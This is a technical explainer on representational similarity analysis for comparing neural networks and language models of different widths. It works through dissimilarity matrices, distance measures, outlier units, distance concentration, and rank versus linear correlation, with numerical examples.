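# Representational similarity analysis for comparing neural networks of different widths

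## Why the activations of two networks cannot be compared directly

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how similarly two systems represent the same inputs. The systems can be two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. Neuroscientists named the method in 2008, and machine learning researchers now use it on language models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) applies it to 16 of them, from variants of GPT-2 to recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. RSA compares networks indirectly because lining up their activations and checking whether they agree doesn't work.

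### What a layer produces

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, usually passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, and outputs one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights. For an input such as a sentence, a layer of d units produces a list of d numbers, called the activation vector for that input. The number d is the layer's width.

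Researchers run n stimuli through the network in a fixed order and stack the layer's activation vectors into a matrix with n rows (one per stimulus) and d columns (one per unit). This n × d matrix is the layer's representation of the stimulus set. Language models need an extra step because they produce a vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) rather than for each sentence. Wu and Khosla averaged the vectors over each sentence's tokens, and in their main analyses they used the next-to-last layer.

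If two language models, one with layers of 768 units and the other with layers of 4,096, process the same 1,000 sentences, a layer of the first yields a 1,000 × 768 matrix of activations and a layer of the second yields a 1,000 × 4,096 matrix. Row 12 describes the same sentence in both matrices, but there is no known relation between their columns. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats each unit as one axis of a space and each stimulus as a point in it. The two models then give two clouds of 1,000 points, one in 768 dimensions and the other in 4,096.

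### Vectors of different length

The simplest way to compare two activation vectors is to subtract one from the other, which requires them to have the same number of entries. If one has 768 entries and the other has 4,096, then 3,328 entries in the longer vector have no counterpart in the shorter one. Correlation also requires paired entries, so it fails for the same reason. *Robusto-1 Dataset* (Cusipuma, Ortega et al., 2025) describes the same problem in neuroscience, with a network layer of more than 1,000 units and an electrode array that records from 80 neurons. The mean squared error between those two sets of activations is undefined.

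The problem also comes up when comparing early and late layers of a single network, because their widths can differ. The image classifiers that Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) studied in *Convergent Learning*, for example, have layers of between 96 and 4,096 units.

Cutting the longer vector down to 768 entries or padding the shorter one with zeros would not give a useful comparison. Both methods assume that entry 5 of one vector corresponds to entry 5 of the other, which is not true even when the widths are equal.

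### Why unit 5 has no known counterpart

The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. If units 5 and 9 are swapped, together with the weights leading into and out of them, the network still computes the same function. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the algebra for reordering a layer's units through that layer's weights and undoing the reordering in the next layer's weights. A layer of 768 units can be ordered in 768! ways, a number of nearly 1,900 digits, without changing the function. Since training starts from random weights, the order a network ends up with is due to chance.

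Two networks can differ by more than the order of their units. Li and colleagues trained four networks of the same design on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each from a different random start. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. The researchers then correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, and paired up the best matches. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some units had no close counterpart. One explanation they suggest is that networks use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six units and another with five, one of the six is left without a match.

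Matching neurons appear to be even rarer in language models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that shared a design and training data but started from different random weights. They correlated neurons across models over 100 million tokens and found each neuron's best match in each of the other models. They then subtracted the neuron's best correlation with a randomly rotated copy of the other model's neurons, to account for matches that arise by chance. In the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) beat this baseline by more than 0.5, compared with about 4% in the small one. They acknowledge that the 0.5 threshold is a judgment call, but if the models differed only in the order of their neurons, every neuron would have a perfect match.

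The few matches between neurons seem to be real. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study of five GPT-2 models, reports that over 80% of these matching, or "universal", neurons stay universal from one stage of training to the next, and that switching them off makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. But there are too few of them to support a comparison of whole layers.

Mixing accounts for at least part of the difference that reordering leaves unexplained. In mixing, one network spreads over many units the information that another keeps in a few. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) ranks the parts of a network by how much mixing they allow without changing its output. Functions that act on each unit separately, such as the GELU found in many language models, allow only reordering. Purely linear parts allow the most, since they permit any mixture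 that the following weights can reverse.

In transformers, the design behind today's language models, units can easily be mixed in the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, examined this stream in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model whose residual stream is 512 units wide. A single rotation carried one copy's activations onto another's, and that rotation looked random. Its measured distance from no rotation was within 0.1% of the value expected for a random one, √(2 × 512) = 32. McCann also trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into more interpretable features, on one copy and applied it to another. It reconstructed the second copy's activations worse than guessing the average every time, but after the rotation it did almost as well as on the copy it was trained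 on. These models are tiny by current standards, and McCann leaves open whether the result holds above 10 billion parameters. Where it does hold, unit 5 in one network corresponds to a little of nearly every unit in the other.

Neuroscientists call this the correspondence problem: nobody knows which units, or which combinations of units, in one system go with which in the other.

### Fit a map, or compare relations

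One workaround is to estimate from data a rotation, or a more flexible transformation, that maps one network's vectors into the other's space, and then measure how closely the two sets of vectors match. McCann's rotation is one such map. But researchers must choose which transformations to allow, and flexible ones need a lot of data. An unrestricted linear map from 768 units to 4,096 has over three million weights, and with fewer than 768 stimuli it can usually fit perfectly, whatever the second network computes.

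RSA instead leaves both spaces unchanged. It measures how far apart stimuli such as "cat" and "dog" are within each network, then compares these distances across the two networks. A made-up example with three stimuli shows why this helps.

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Cat to dog | Cat to car | Dog to car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 units) | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | (0, 12) | 1 | 13 | 12.1 |
| B (2 units) | (0, 5) | (1, 5) | (12, 0) | 1 | 13 | 12.1 |
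| C (3 units) | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 1) | (0, 0, 12) | 1 | 13 | 12.1 |

Network B is network A with its two units swapped, so their activations are far apart on every stimulus when compared unit by unit. Network C spreads A's first unit over two units, so its activation vectors have more entries than A's and cannot be subtracted from them. The distances between stimuli are still the same in all three networks.

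In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman called this idea second-order isomorphism. A first-order match would require an internal representation to resemble the thing it stands for, or one system's elements to resemble another's. A second-order match requires only that the relations between elements agree. For example, the brain state for red doesn't have to be red, but it should be closer to the brain state for orange than to the one for blue. Edelman (1996) built a theory of vision on this idea in *Representation is Representation of Similarities*, proposing that the visual system represents a shape by its similarity to a set of reference shapes.

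Comparing relations still requires a correspondence between the rows of the two matrices. Row 12, for example, must belong to the same sentence in both. The experimenter knows this correspondence because they chose the sentences.

### From colour networks to brain scans

The first people to compare neural networks this way quantitatively seem to have been responding to a philosophical dispute. Paul Churchland had proposed that concepts are similar when they lie close together in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this does not help us compare two minds, since nobody can say when two such spaces have the same dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare the spaces without matching their dimensions, by measuring the distances between points in each space and correlating the two lists of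 distances. This works even if the dimensions differ in meaning or number.

They tested this on small networks that sorted light readings from 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. In one experiment they varied the width of the hidden layer from 1 to 10 units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Those with 3 to 10 arranged the colours in much the same way, with an average correlation of 0.934 between their hidden-layer distances. These distances had a correlation of only 0.232 with the input distances, so the networks weren't just copying their input.

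When Laakso and Cottrell gave some networks a different encoding, which numbered the samples in sequence, those networks agreed with one another just as well, but the correlation across the two encodings fell to about 0.3. They attributed the drop to shorter training. Some of the 0.934 may also come from the task itself, since any network that sorts colours into five groups will tend to put the same samples close together. An expanded version of the paper followed in 2000.

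The name came from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity, but no one knew which unit in a model corresponded to which cell or voxel in a recording. A voxel is a small block of tissue whose activity functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates from blood oxygen. They called this the "correspondency" problem. To get around it, they turned each system's activity into a table of dissimilarities between stimuli, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and compared the tables.

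Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, compared 674 neurons from two monkeys with 316 voxels from each of four people, responding to the same 92 images. They point out that an exact neuron-to-neuron correspondence can't exist even within one species, because individuals have different numbers of neurons. The two species' dissimilarity tables still matched well. In both, living things grouped apart from objects, and faces formed a tight cluster. Kriegeskorte (2009), in *Relating population-code representations between man, monkey, and computational models*, likens the fine pattern of activity to a fingerprint, which is unique to each individual, and the brain region to the finger, which has the same function in everyone.

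### The procedure in four steps

van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide the work into four steps. For two neural networks they come to this:

1. Run the same stimulus set through both networks and record one layer's activation vector for each stimulus.
2. Within each network separately, measure how dissimilar the vectors are for every pair of stimuli, and enter the results in that network's RDM. The size of this table depends only on the number of stimuli. When Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, used 50 images, they got a 50 × 50 table from 30 voxels of brain tissue and another 50 × 50 table from each of their image and language networks.
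3. Correlate the two tables, entry by entry. The result is the RSA score.
4. Work out how far to trust the score, given what chance alone would produce and how much the result might shift with other stimuli.

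## How a dissimilarity matrix is built

An RDM has one row and one column for each stimulus. The entry in row i and column j is

Dᵢⱼ = δ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activation vectors for stimuli i and j, and δ is a dissimilarity measure, a rule that turns two vectors into one number. A small number means that the layer responds to the two stimuli in much the same way. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe the most basic kind of RDM. It is symmetric, because cat to dog is the same comparison as dog to cat, and its diagonal is all zeros, because no stimulus differs from itself.

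δ returns a single number however long its two inputs are, so the size of the resulting n × n table does not depend on the width d. The table has n(n−1)/2 distinct pairs, or 499,500 for 1,000 sentences.

This example uses two made-up models and four stimuli. Model A has two units, and its activation vectors are cat (0, 0), dog (1, 0), car (4, 3) and truck (4, 5). Model B has three units, and its vectors are cat (0, 0, 0), dog (2, 0, 0), car (2, 3, 6) and truck (2, 3, 7). The straight-line (Euclidean) distance from cat to car is √(4² + 3²) = 5 in model A and √(2² + 3² + 6²) = 7 in model B. The same formula gives the distances for the other pairs.

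| Model A | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6.40 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 4.24 | 5.83 |
| Car | 5 | 4.24 | 0 | 2 |
| Truck | 6.40 | 5.83 | 2 | 0 |

| Model B | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 7 | 7.87 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 6.71 | 7.62 |
| Car | 7 | 6.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 7.87 | 7.62 | 1 | 0 |

Both models put the animals close together, the vehicles close together, and the two groups far apart. The closest pair is cat and dog in model A, but car and truck in model B. Correlating the two tables gives a score for how closely they match.

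### Choosing a measure

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, use "distance" loosely, for any function that assigns a non-negative number to a pair of vectors. Three such functions are common in work on neural networks. For two activation vectors a and b, with aₖ the activation of unit k and ā the average of a over its units, they are:

- **Euclidean distance**, √Σₖ(aₖ − bₖ)², which keeps both the mean and the length of each vector.
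- **Cosine distance**, 1 − Σₖaₖbₖ / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It depends only on the angle between the vectors, so it discards their lengths.
- **Correlation distance**, 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between a and b across units. It equals the cosine distance after subtracting ā from every entry of a and b̄ from every entry of b, so it discards each vector's mean as well as its length.

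The three are close relatives. If both vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between them is exactly twice the cosine distance. If they also have mean zero, it is twice the correlation distance. What separates the measures is how much they strip from the vectors first, and that can reverse the order of pairs. Here are the distances from the vector (1, 2, 3) to three altered copies of it:

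| Change to (1, 2, 3) | Result | Euclidean | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every unit | (2, 4, 6) | 3.74 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1 to every unit | (2, 3, 4) | 1.73 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Swap the last two units | (1, 3, 2) | 1.41 | 0.071 | 0.5 |

The doubled copy is the farthest of the three from the original by Euclidean distance and the nearest by cosine distance. The first two copies both have a correlation distance of zero from the original.

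In model A, dog (1, 0) and car (4, 3) have a correlation distance of 0 because the first unit is higher than the second by 1 in both. Car and truck (4, 5) have a correlation distance of 2, the largest possible value, because truck's second unit is higher than its first. Neither measure is defined for cat, because a vector of zeros has no direction. Two units are an extreme case, since removing the mean and the length leaves only the sign of the difference between them, but wide layers lose the mean and the length too.

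Removing the mean and length is a loss only if they contain useful information. Brain imaging researchers have a good reason to remove the mean, because each voxel pools the activity of many neurons, which exaggerates overall activity relative to the finer pattern. Network activations don't have this distortion. Removing the length can also mislead, because two stimuli that barely activate a layer may produce tiny, unrelated vectors with a Euclidean distance near 0 but a correlation distance near 1. Correlation distance is still a standard choice, and Wu and Khosla used it for their language models.

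### Noisy activations

Brain recordings vary from one presentation of a stimulus to the next, as do the activations of a network with a random component, such as one that switches off units at random. If this variation adds independent noise with variance σ² to each of the d units, the expected squared Euclidean distance between two recorded vectors is 2dσ² larger than the true one, so two stimuli with identical true responses will look different. Noise that is the same for all stimuli adds the same amount to every pair and leaves their order unchanged on average, but if some stimuli are noisier than others, pairs that include them will look too dissimilar.

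The cross-validated Mahalanobis distance, or "crossnobis", corrects this. It requires at least two independent recordings of each stimulus. With a′ and b′ from the first recording and a″ and b″ from the second, it is

(a′ − b′)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a″ − b″)

where S is the covariance matrix of the noise across units. S⁻¹ gives noisy units less weight and discounts noise that several units share. The bias disappears because the formula multiplies a difference from one recording by a difference from the other. The noise in the two recordings is unrelated, so its products average out to zero. If two stimuli have the same true response, the estimate scatters around zero and is sometimes negative. Researchers keep the negative values, since replacing them with zeros would bring the bias back.

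This measure keeps the mean and the length, and it equals the squared Euclidean distance when there is no noise and S is the identity matrix. Most trained networks return exactly the same activations each time they receive the same input, so comparisons between them rarely need this measure.

### From many vectors to one

All these measures need one vector per stimulus, but a layer often produces many. For language models, researchers usually take the last token's vector or the average over tokens. When Wu and Khosla averaged, they left out the padding that brings short sentences up to a common length and special tokens, such as those that mark the start of a text.

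The argument for representing a sentence by its last token's vector is that, in most current language models, only that vector can draw on the whole sentence. These models are causal, so each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Averaging all the tokens' vectors mixes in those from early tokens, which had little context.

Even so, averaging token vectors has usually worked at least as well. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) compares averaging the vectors of a sentence's last few tokens with joining them end to end. It also reports that an informal trial with the last token alone gave similar patterns but a weaker signal. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), averaging behaved much like max pooling, which keeps each unit's largest value over the tokens, while last-token vectors could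 be unstable in causal models. The same choice arises for single words, because models often split a word into several tokens. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) tested four options on eight models, and averaging the word's own tokens gave the most consistent results.

The choice of tokens to average also matters. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) prompted the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in an image caption. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA, to measure how well its vectors matched an image model's arrangement of the corresponding pictures. Averaging over the 128 generated tokens gave a better match than any one of them alone, while averaging over the prompt did no better than taking one token near its end. The generated tokens also matched the images much better than the prompt tokens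 did, at 0.410 against 0.184. Most RSA studies of language models feed in a sentence and generate nothing, so they have only prompt tokens to average, and averaging may add little. A careful study would build the RDM both from the average and from a single token, and check that its conclusion holds.

Researchers face a similar choice with image models. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and produces a vector for each, plus one for an extra "class token" that many models use to classify the image. Researchers can take the class token's vector or average the patch vectors. Wang and colleagues averaged over the spatial positions of their image model.

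A convolutional network produces a grid with a set of channels (feature detectors) at every position. Averaging over positions gives one number per channel, which records what is in the image but not where. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) uses this method. With a 512-channel layer, each photograph becomes a list of 512 numbers, and the Euclidean distances between the lists for 1,000 photographs form a 1,000 × 1,000 representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM).

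Flattening a convolutional layer's grid of activations into one long vector keeps the positions, so a dog on the left and the same dog on the right can look very different. Flattened vectors are also huge. The first convolutional layer of ResNet18, a common image classifier, produces 112 × 112 positions × 64 channels, or 802,816 numbers, for a standard photograph. *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026) flattened ResNet18's convolutional layers and then reduced each layer to 1,000 dimensions. The reduction can rotate the axes, so the paper used cosine distance for the network, which rotation doesn't change. Rotation would have changed correlation distance, which subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, because that mean depends on the axes.

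### Standardizing the units

Researchers sometimes standardize each unit before measuring distances. They subtract the unit's average over all stimuli and divide by its standard deviation, so that every unit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Correlation distance also involves centering, but across each row of the activation matrix (one stimulus, all units) rather than each column (one unit, all stimuli).

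Subtracting the column averages changes cosine and correlation distances but not Euclidean distances, because it subtracts the same vector from both members of each pair. Dividing by the standard deviations changes all three and gives a nearly silent unit as much influence as a highly active one. The result also depends on the stimulus set, because adding stimuli shifts the averages and standard deviations.

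Standardizing can change the ranking of cosine similarities slightly or greatly. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) reports the rank correlation between cosine similarities before and after standardizing, for four sets of sentences containing noun compounds. For a multilingual sentence-embedding model, the correlation was at least 0.95 on all four sets. For LLaMA2, it was between 0.93 and 0.96 on three sets, but only 0.65 on English sentences with a neutral context.

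### When a few units dominate

Standardizing matters most in transformers, where a few units can have activations far larger than the rest. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that the largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

A single unit whose activation differs greatly between stimuli can outweigh all the others. Suppose a layer has 768 units and two stimuli differ by 10 on one of them and by 0.3 on each of the other 767. The first unit adds 100 to the squared Euclidean distance, and the rest together add 69. Cosine and correlation are also computed from sums over units, so a single unit can dominate them too.

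*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much single units contribute to cosine similarity in four older language models with 768 units per layer (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet). In two late layers of XLNet, one unit contributed at least 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. A high average isn't necessarily a problem for RSA, though. A unit that is large but nearly constant pushes all the cosines towards 1, but the other units still determine which pairs are closest. Large units cause problems when they also vary a lot between stimuli.

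To check for that, they removed the most influential units and measured how well the new cosine similarities predicted the old ones. After removing one unit from XLNet's last layer, the new similarities explained only 2.8% of the variance in the old ones. For GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one unit and 23% after removing three. For Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, it was 99.8% after removing one. Comparing two RDMs by rank wouldn't fix this, because the large units have already determined the order of the pairs.

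These dominant units, which Timkey and van Schijndel call "rogue dimensions", responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. An RDM built from raw token vectors may therefore partly reflect punctuation. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the units that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the model's predictions, so the distances were poor evidence of what those predictions depended on.

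Some newer and larger models have the problem too. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 text models of up to seven billion parameters on seven datasets of sentence pairs labelled for properties such as similarity in meaning. In nine of the models, a single unit held more than 1% of the total variance. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with one unit holding 41% of the variance and random sentences having an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Switching from cosine to correlation distance doesn't help, since the two ordered the pairs almost identically in every model.

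Several remedies do help:

- **Standardizing** was the most successful of the methods that Timkey and van Schijndel compared. They scored each by how well the resulting similarities matched people's judgments of word similarity. Without correction, the match dropped sharply in late layers, which might suggest that those layers lose information about word meaning. After standardizing, the late layers did about as well as the middle ones.
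- **Removing the top directions** means deleting the few directions along which the vectors vary most. In Parupudi's nine affected models, deleting ten raised cosine's average rank correlation with the labels from 0.324 to 0.417. Deleting ten random directions barely narrowed the gap between cosine and the best alternative measure. In the ten unaffected models, deleting the top ten slightly lowered the correlation, because those directions held useful information.
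- **Ranking the units** within each vector before comparing them limits a huge activation to being merely the highest rank. On the affected models this improved on cosine by 0.053. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones improved on it by 0.028.
- **Clipping** caps extreme values. Wang and colleagues capped activations at the 95th percentile of their absolute values before scaling each vector to length 1.

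These gains are improvements in agreement with human judgments or dataset labels. The same fix may not make an RSA score between two networks more accurate, but it does make the score depend on more of each layer.

Deleting the units with the largest activations is riskier than standardizing them, which keeps the units but reduces their share of the distance. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) presents evidence that these units overlap substantially with those a model most needs for a given subject area. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 and XLNet results, but the models differ, and a unit can be important to a model even if it shouldn't account for nearly all of a distance.

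### Why distances bunch together in wide layers

Width also has an effect, even when no unit dominates. The correlation between two independent vectors, each made of d independent Gaussian numbers, has mean 0 and variance 1/(d − 1). *Concentration inequalities for the sample correlation coefficient* (Salnikov, 2024) gives this result for samples of three or more observations. Here each unit is one observation, so the sample size is the width of the layer.

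The correlation between two random d-dimensional vectors has variance 1/(d − 1). Subtracting a vector's mean removes one dimension, and correlation ignores length, so each vector becomes a random point on a sphere in d − 1 dimensions. If the sphere is rotated so that the first point lies on the first axis, the correlation is the second point's first coordinate. That point's squared coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/(d − 1), which is the variance because the correlation averages zero. Cosine similarity skips the subtraction, so its variance is 1/d, as derived in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026).

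Correlation distances between random vectors cluster around 1, with a standard deviation of 1/√(d − 1), where d is the number of units. That is 0.33 for 10 units, 0.036 for 768 and 0.016 for 4,096. Salnikov simulated the 10-unit case 10,000 times and got 0.332.

Euclidean distances also become more alike as width grows, but only relative to their size. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) shows that the average distance between random vectors grows in proportion to √d, where d is the number of dimensions, while the spread around it stays about the same. For standard Gaussian units, a typical distance is about 39 ± 1 at width 768 and 91 ± 1 at width 4,096.

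If the activations aren't centered on zero, cosine similarities still bunch together, but around a value other than zero. The formula in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) gives 0.75 for activations spread evenly between 0 and 1. In many networks, some layers never have negative activations, so even unrelated stimuli can have a high cosine similarity. Correlation distance removes the shared offset from zero that causes this.

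Real layers aren't random, and bunching depends less on the number of units than on how many directions the activations vary in. Parupudi estimates that GPT-2 uses only about two of its 768 dimensions. A dominant unit pushes its cosines close to 1, which is a separate problem from width and needs its own remedy. Related stimuli are also noticeably more similar to each other than other pairs are, as with cat and dog in both example models.

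In a wide layer with activity spread over many directions, most entries in the RDM can be nearly equal. Small changes, such as a different way of pooling tokens, can then reorder many pairs. Even when two RDMs use the same measure, the same value can mean different things at different widths. For example, a correlation of 0.1 between two stimuli is 2.8 standard deviations above the average for random vectors at width 768, and 6.4 at width 4,096.

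## Why the upper triangles are compared by Spearman correlation

Once each network has an RDM, the next step is to turn the two tables into one number. The usual formula is

RSA(A, B) = ρₛ(vec(Dᴬ), vec(Dᴮ)), taken over all i < j

Dᴬ and Dᴮ are the RDMs of networks A and B. vec lists the entries above the diagonal (those with i < j) row by row: D₁₂, D₁₃, and so on up to D₁ₙ, then D₂₃ and onward. ρₛ is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value in a list with its rank and then takes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Wu and Khosla use this formula for every pair of their 16 language models.

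The lower triangle is excluded because it repeats the upper one. Including it would count every pair of stimuli twice, which would not change the correlation but would make the sample look twice as large. Some researchers use the lower triangle instead, as in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, and get the same score.

The diagonal is left out because it is zero by definition in every network and so carries no information about how two networks differ. Including it would also raise all the scores. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) excludes comparisons of a stimulus with itself for this reason, since every model predicts them correctly.

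The upper triangle is enough only if the table is symmetric. Wu and Khosla also build tables whose rows are original sentences and whose columns are altered versions of those sentences. The distance from sentence 3 to the altered sentence 8 generally differs from the distance from sentence 8 to the altered sentence 3, so for these tables they keep both triangles and drop only the diagonal.

### Finishing the four-stimulus example

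Models A and B each have six distances above the diagonal. Ranking them from smallest to largest gives:

| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Cat, car | 5 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Cat, truck | 6.40 | 6 | 7.87 | 6 |
| Dog, car | 4.24 | 3 | 6.71 | 3 |
| Dog, truck | 5.83 | 5 | 7.62 | 5 |
| Car, truck | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The ranks differ for only two pairs, by 1 each. When no values tie, Spearman's correlation equals 1 − 6Σδ² / (m³ − m), where m is the number of entries and δ is the difference between an entry's two ranks. Here m = 6 and Σδ² = 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.943.

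Pearson's correlation uses the distances themselves. Subtracting each list's mean, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives 30.94. The sums of squares around the means are 23.15 for A and 46.21 for B, so the correlation is 30.94 / √(23.15 × 46.21) = 0.946.

The two measures nearly agree here, but that is luck. With other distances they can come out far apart, in either direction.

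### The case for ranks

Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlation because they prefer to assume only that a model predicts the order of the dissimilarities, not that the two sets of dissimilarities are linearly related. They were writing about brain recordings, where the scanner may make the relationship between the true and measured distances nonlinear.

Even when no scanner is involved, the distances in one network can be a nonlinear function of the distances in another. Suppose network P places four stimuli along a line, at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7. In network Q, the cosine distance between two stimuli is 1 − e⁻ᵈ, where d is their distance in P. Q's distances level off near 1 as d grows, as cosine distances between unrelated stimuli often do.

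| Stimuli (by position in P) | 0 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 0 and 3 | 3 and 7 | 1 and 7 | 0 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in P | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Distance in Q | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.950 | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Both networks order the six pairs identically, so Spearman's correlation is 1. Pearson's is 0.80, although Q's distances follow exactly from P's.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) includes a short proof that applying a strictly increasing function to the distances never changes Spearman's correlation. Such a function keeps larger distances larger and equal distances equal, so it leaves every rank unchanged, and Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks. A researcher who uses ranks therefore needn't choose between Euclidean and squared Euclidean distance. Squaring the distances in the four-stimulus example changes Pearson's correlation from 0.946 to 0.955 but leaves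 Spearman's at 0.943.

Spearman and Pearson correlations both stay the same if every distance in one network is multiplied by 100 or increased by 5. They respond differently only to nonlinear transformations. The arbitrary scale of the distances is therefore not a reason to prefer Spearman, although people also defend it on that ground. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, a 2025 comparison of image models with human judgments, for example, wrongly gives scale invariance as the property that Spearman has and Pearson lacks.

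### What ranks throw away

Because Spearman correlation ignores the curve, it also ignores the size of the gaps. Suppose network R is the same as network P except that the fourth stimulus moves from position 7 to position 100. The distances, in the same order as in the table, become 1, 2, 3, 97, 99 and 100. The fourth stimulus is now an extreme outlier, but the order of the pairs hasn't changed, so the Spearman correlation between P and R is still 1, while the Pearson correlation is 0.88.

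Whether a Spearman correlation of 1 is appropriate depends on why the relationship between the two sets of distances is curved. If Q differs from P only because cosine distance levels off, it is sensible to ignore the difference. But R differs greatly from P on one stimulus, and the score should probably reflect that. Pearson's correlation doesn't solve the problem, because it is lower for Q (0.80) than for R (0.88). A scatter plot of one network's distances against the other's would show the difference immediately and takes little effort to make.

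A more serious problem for wide layers is that ranks magnify small differences among nearly equal distances. Here are six made-up distances in two networks that agree about everything large:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Second network | 0.20 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

No distance differs by more than 0.04 between the two networks, and the Pearson correlation between their upper triangles is 0.996, but the Spearman correlation is −0.14. Spearman correlation uses only the ranks of the distances, so it gives the step from 0.98 to 0.99 the same weight as the step from 0.20 to 0.98.

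The effect doesn't go away with more stimuli. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, ten on each of 100 topics, and both networks place two sentences on the same topic at a distance of about 0.3 and all other pairs at about 1. Every distance also has independent random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.036, the figure for random vectors at width 768. The networks agree perfectly about which sentences share a topic and about nothing else. Only a fraction p = 0.9% of the pairs share a topic. These pairs fill the lowest 0.9% of ranks, and the order of the remaining 99.1% is noise, so Spearman's correlation is about 3p(1 − p) = 0.03. Pearson's is about 0.77, because the gap between 0.3 and 1 is large compared with the scatter.

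Both correlations are correct, but Spearman's 0.03 mainly reflects unrelated sentences, because most pairs in this example are unrelated. It would badly mislead a reader who wants to know whether two networks group sentences by topic. Pearson's 0.77 is a better guide to that, but it would be just as misleading about whether the networks agree on unrelated sentences. Real sentences are related to varying degrees, so real layers should rarely show such an extreme gap. Still, if Spearman is far below Pearson, the first thing to check is whether the distances are bunched.

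### The alternatives

Schütt and colleagues sort the measures by how much they assume about the distances. The strictest measure subtracts one RDM from the other and requires the values to match, which makes little sense for two networks whose distances are on different scales. Each looser measure ignores a further property of the distances.

| Measure | Score for models A and B | What leaves the score unchanged | When to use it |
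|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.989 | Multiplying all of a network's distances by a positive constant | Zero distance has a clear meaning, and ratios between distances matter |
| Pearson | 0.946 | The same, and adding a constant | The sizes of the gaps matter, and a straight-line relationship is plausible |
| Spearman | 0.943 | Any strictly increasing transformation | Only the order matters, and ties are rare |
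| Kendall's tau-a | 0.867 | Any strictly increasing transformation | Only the order matters, and a model predicts many ties |
| Rho-a | 0.943 | Any strictly increasing transformation | As for tau-a, but quicker to compute |

Cosine similarity here compares two whole lists of distances, which is a separate step from using cosine distance to build an RDM. It is Pearson's correlation without subtracting the means, so it suits cross-validated distances, which have a meaningful zero.

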